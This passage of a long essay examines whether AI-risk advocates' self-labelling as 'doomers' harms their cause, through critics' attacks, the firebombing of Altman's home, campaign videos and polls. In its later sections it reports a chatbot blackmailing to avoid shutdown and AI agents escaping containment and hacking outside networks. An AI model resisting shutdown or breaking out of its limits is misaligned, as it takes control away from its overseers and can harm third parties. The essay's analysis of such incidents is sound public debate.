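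When opponents suddenly needed an insult, "doomer" was still among the first they used, which counts against the idea that anyone has defused the word. But Johnston, who is openly sympathetic to the safety groups, chose accounts because they were attacking those groups, so his collection can't show how most people use the word. A count of tweets also can't show whether readers were persuaded.

Johnston thinks the campaign was working and gives two examples from the top of government. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax, and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism". Neither post contains the word "doomer". The slogan suggests that a better name would not solve the problem, because "effective altruism" is a flattering name that the movement chose for itself.

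Sacks now gave two further explanations for the alarm. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported his suggestion that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said, "I think this is becoming a panic". The two are compatible only if somebody orchestrated the resignation to start a panic, and neither concerns self-labelling.

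Critics elsewhere in the press mostly criticised the AI companies. In the Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) accused Silicon Valley's leaders of offering "millenarian narratives", which applied Andreessen's comparison to people in his own industry. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had just called for a slowdown, and Lennard found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does, whether or not the executives believe what they say.

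A sentence by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) comes closest to what one would expect if adopting the word had confirmed the image of a sect. He wrote that online forums for effective altruism and AI safety "have long pustulated with excitable discussions of 'p(doom)'", and the editors also displayed the sentence separately. Talk of p(doom) therefore does give critics something to quote. But Seymour mentioned it to show that such claims were old and that people like Coxon made them in good faith, not to mock the catchy term or the numerical estimates.

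He mainly objected to the theory. He argued that a language model is a fixed mathematical function with no more inner purpose than a thermostat. In his view, researchers describe it as having goals because that description predicts its behaviour, then mistakenly treat those goals as real causes that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on. An advocate could answer that a chess program has no inner life either, but still captures its opponent's pieces. For safety, the important question is whether the behaviour continues when people try to stop it, and that should be tested by experiments on AI systems, whatever one thinks of the people asking.

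In his October article for Prospect, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complained that journalists had accepted the warnings without asking where they came from. His example was a BBC interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the industry has spent years training the public to react this way by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work nobody else can judge. He calls people in the industry "boosters or doomers" and doubts that the difference is very clear.

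Steven Pinker opened his November essay in Quillette with a passage from "AI 2027" in which an AI releases biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He noted that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, which would make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. One of Pinker's links for those odds is to Alexander's post "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)". Alexander had tried to distance himself from the label, but this made no difference because Pinker was quoting his estimate.

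### Prophets and salesmen

In September, people often conflated two accusations about the warnings. One was that they come from a sect whose members sincerely believe something absurd. The other was that they are a sales pitch, on the reasoning that if a product might destroy the world, it must be very powerful and worth investing in. Seymour called this "criti-hype", the technology scholar Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Kat Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic proclamations a tried-and-true way for the industry to build market hype, and said they also terrorised the public. When she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, she received many messages from anxious people and from people who couldn't see why any company would advertise like this.

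Evidence that an AI risk advocate isn't motivated by money tends to support the accusation that he belongs to a sect. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a strong answer to anyone who thinks he had a financial motive, but a devout member of a sect would also give up a fortune for a belief.

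The sales-pitch theory is more plausible for the companies than for someone who has quit one. Axios noted that Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But he said that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, which would be an odd way to attract investors, and Lennard acknowledged that AI shares fell during the scare.

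Seymour's view seems to have softened within days. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply by Leigh Phillips, quotes a post in which Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. In his article, Seymour accepted that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said, but argued that their fears still served the industry. This argument is better because it doesn't require anyone to be lying, though it leaves open whether the fears are correct. Phillips conceded that earlier alarms about overpopulation, the millennium bug and black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had come to nothing, but used the story of the boy who cried wolf to argue that a danger can be real despite false alarms.

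The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls the companies' warnings "doom trolling". He imagines Ford publishing a glossy report warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and explaining that it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the AI companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are spreading anxiety among millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. By including the less cautious carmakers, Newport anticipates the reply that a company stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody worse, which is roughly what Anthropic says.

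"Doom trolling" is an odd attack on doomers because it doesn't apply to the most famous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares have no AI product to sell, and they agree with the first half of Newport's dilemma.

Newport also made the religious charge. The day after Coxon's resignation, he wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that some people at these companies saw themselves as prophets of a "digital deity" that would heal the world or destroy it. He offered this as a guess at why they were building the systems that worried him, AI agents that had hacking tools and few restrictions and ran for days without supervision. Although he doesn't expect such agents to become superintelligent, he wants the companies to stop building them, which is much the same restraint that many of the people he was criticising want.

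| Critic | Target | What the charge mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, a16z, 2023 | AI risk advocates | Their claims, proposals and donors |
| Sacks, quoted by Roytburg, 2025 | Advocacy groups | Money and a comparison of polls |
| Accounts studied by Johnston, 2026 | Advocates and their organisations | Links to effective altruism and to the left |
| Lennard, The Intercept | AI executives | The content and timing of their claims |
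| Seymour, Jacobin | AI insiders | Their claims, with p(doom) talk as an illustration |
| Ball, Prospect | The AI industry | Its claims and its control of the debate |
| Newport | AI companies | A mismatch between claims and conduct |
| Pinker, opening of the Quillette essay | Scott Alexander | A published scenario and his stated odds |

None of these charges depends on an advocate having called himself a doomer. Some critics have treated jokes about p(doom) as signs of a cult, so the sect hypothesis has some basis, but the most prominent attacks could have appeared unchanged if Liron Shapira had given his show another name. The estimates did much more damage than the jokes. This evidence is limited, because a critic may get the impression of a cult from a jingle and then cite something more respectable in print.

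### Whether the word has become milder

If adopting the word defused it, we would also expect more neutral use, and there is some. In January, Fortune (2026) described "the so-called AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That description isn't hostile, although "so-called" distances Fortune from the term, and the definition is loose enough to include someone who worries only about jobs. On the day Coxon resigned, Jacobin published Garrison Lovely's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). Its subtitle accepts that AI poses existential risks, so "doomerism" there must mean something like despair.

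Journalists seem to have picked up "doomer" because it is short and readers recognise it. Their use of it does not look like the result of people reclaiming the word, as campaigners did with "queer", in which outsiders learned to hear pride. Journalists have not settled on a meaning, either. For Sacks, a doomer is an enemy of the AI industry. Ball finds doomers inside the industry, and Tenbarge treats AI doomerism as the industry's own publicity. Someone who read all three would have trouble saying whether doomers oppose the AI companies or want them to succeed.

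The insult seems to have worked less well in September, at least with some people. Common Dreams quoted a software developer who wrote that dismissing the insiders as doomers was "no longer a serious response" because the people closest to the technology were growing uneasy. If he is typical, the word lost force mainly because of who was issuing the warnings, not because some of them had adopted the label.

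### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The accusation of violence has harmed people called doomers more than any joke has. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco while his family was inside, and the next day there was a shooting at or near the house. The Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The suspect had apparently joined PauseAI's online chat group and left a couple of dozen messages, but found no one there who agreed. OpenAI's Chris Lehane blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and Andreessen treated the PauseAI connection as confirmation of what he had long said.

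He had been saying it since March 2023, when Yudkowsky called in *Time* for governments to shut down all large AI training runs. Yudkowsky wrote that governments should make agreements to stop the work moving abroad and "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". A few days after the attack on Altman's house, Shapira debated that sentence in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* with John Alioto, an AI engineer who thought such language had helped create the atmosphere for the attack.

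Shapira defended the proposal by arguing that every law ultimately rests on force. He said a treaty could play out in many ways, and in nearly all of them countries comply, so nobody gets hurt. The airstrike would happen only if a country broke the rules and ignored every milder response. He said it was actively misleading to describe the whole proposal as a call for violence.

Alioto replied, correctly, that the sentence made no exception for allies or for countries that had never signed. Yudkowsky's preceding sentence is about a country "outside the agreement", which can't have broken a treaty it didn't join. That makes the proposal more aggressive than ordinary law enforcement, and Shapira's comparison works only for signatories. But Yudkowsky was still proposing that governments act openly, after negotiating, which is different from an attack by an individual with a bottle of petrol.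 Alioto accepted this much, saying at the outset that Shapira was not to blame for somebody else's crime.

Alioto also accused Shapira of a double standard, saying he could follow a long chain of steps from today's chatbots to the end of the world but had trouble with the short one from talk of airstrikes to a firebomb. It can be consistent to accept one chain and reject the other if the evidence for each step differs. Still, people who ask the public to take a 10% risk seriously should think hard about a small risk that their words will lead a reader to violence. Alioto told advocates to follow the example of Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons by argument, and not that of the Weather Underground, which planted bombs.

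Alioto made his case by linking the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the April Fools' Day essay about dignity, and the airstrikes. This is one of the clearer cases of an opponent using the movement's gallows humour against it. He did not need the label "doomer" to make his case, but Shapira supplied it himself when he asked whether the policy was a bad part of what "us doomers" were proposing.

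The label helped other accusers. As Shapira pointed out, Yudkowsky is not a member of PauseAI. The alleged attacker had read Yudkowsky and briefly joined PauseAI. "Doomers" covers all three, so Lehane could blame the group without saying which of its members had said what. Advocates who call themselves doomers make this slightly easier, but Lehane could have used the word even if none of them had adopted it.

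### Campaigns that leave the word out

Most organised campaigns don't call themselves doomers. One example is ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence and pays or sponsors established video makers to discuss the danger. One of the videos was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", an alarming title that doesn't ask viewers to identify with a group. According to the Inquirer, one paid collaboration in 2025 reached 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored reached 1.8 million. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total.

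The sponsored videos, which leave out "doomer", got 1.8 million views, around 200 times as many as ControlAI's whole channel, because SciShow and the other creators already had viewers. ControlAI's channel leaves out the word too, but even if each of its 8,000 views had lasted an hour, they would add up to less than half of the 20,000 hours that Shapira's Doom Debates gets in a month. Any effect of the word is far too small to see next to the effect of the creators' existing audiences, so comparing the videos' views with Shapira's following doesn't show that leaving it out attracts more people.

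View counts also don't measure how many viewers were persuaded. Hank Green, who runs SciShow, took the sponsorship but says he still leans towards thinking it's silly to believe AI would kill us.

The same article contains a better clue about wording. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. It flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. This suggests that one word can matter a great deal on YouTube. Jeffrey Ladish tells strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and they ask to hear more. But both men were using frightening claims, which may attract people who would be put off by a label such as "doomer" for those who make them.

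### What opinion polls can show

By the autumn of 2026, worry about AI was widespread in the United States. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and in all of them more Americans were negative than positive about AI.

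The polls can't show that the word "doomer" has done no harm, because nobody knows what the answers would have been without it. Quinnipiac's 73% could reflect either a loss or a gain. If the label put off five people in every hundred, 78% would otherwise have been concerned about survival, and the word has lost the movement a good deal of support. If it instead made the subject more memorable and won over five in every hundred, the figure would otherwise have been 68%.

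Too much else had changed. AI had become far more capable, and over the summer OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had escaped containment and reached outside networks. A reporter for Fortune (2026) thought the OpenAI incident had given people a tangible example of AI going rogue, and that worries about jobs and data centres' power use had made them readier to listen. Axios also noted that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs and electricity bills long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Coxon followed, and Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that Johnston cites, found that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year.

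The questions also measure different things. Someone might answer "too fast" because they fear extinction or because their employer has just started using a chatbot. "Somewhat or very concerned" combines passing worry with dread. 73% can be concerned about survival even though the Seismic Foundation, some months earlier, found existential risk at the bottom of the public's list of concerns, because people can worry about it and still worry more about everything else on the list.

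### The missing experiment

No one arguing about "doomer" has cited an experiment that isolates the word's effect, and there may not be one. Johnston's collection of tweets comes closest to a study of how people use the word, but it covers only hostile accounts over a few weeks. The experiments on reclaiming other insults are better designed, but they concern slurs for groups such as gay men, who, unlike AI risk advocates, don't have to convince anyone that a forecast is right.

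The experiment to test Shapira's case for the word could also test self-labelling if it included a third group. One group would hear a warning from someone introduced as an AI safety advocate, another would hear it from someone introduced as an "AI doomer", and the third would hear it from a speaker who cheerfully called himself a doomer. The researchers would ask everyone whether the speaker thought disaster was avoidable, whether he seemed to belong to a cult, and whether governments should act on what he said. Comparing the third group with the second would show whether claiming the word helps when an opponent will use it anyway, and comparing it with the first would show whether the speaker would have done better not to mention it.

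A survey would need roughly 1,600 people in each group, or nearly 5,000 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. That is a large survey, but a movement with donors like Moskovitz and Tallinn could afford it. It would measure only first impressions. To learn the effect of years of repetition, someone would also have to go through opponents' posts from before and after Shapira started his show and count how often they quote an advocate calling himself a doomer.
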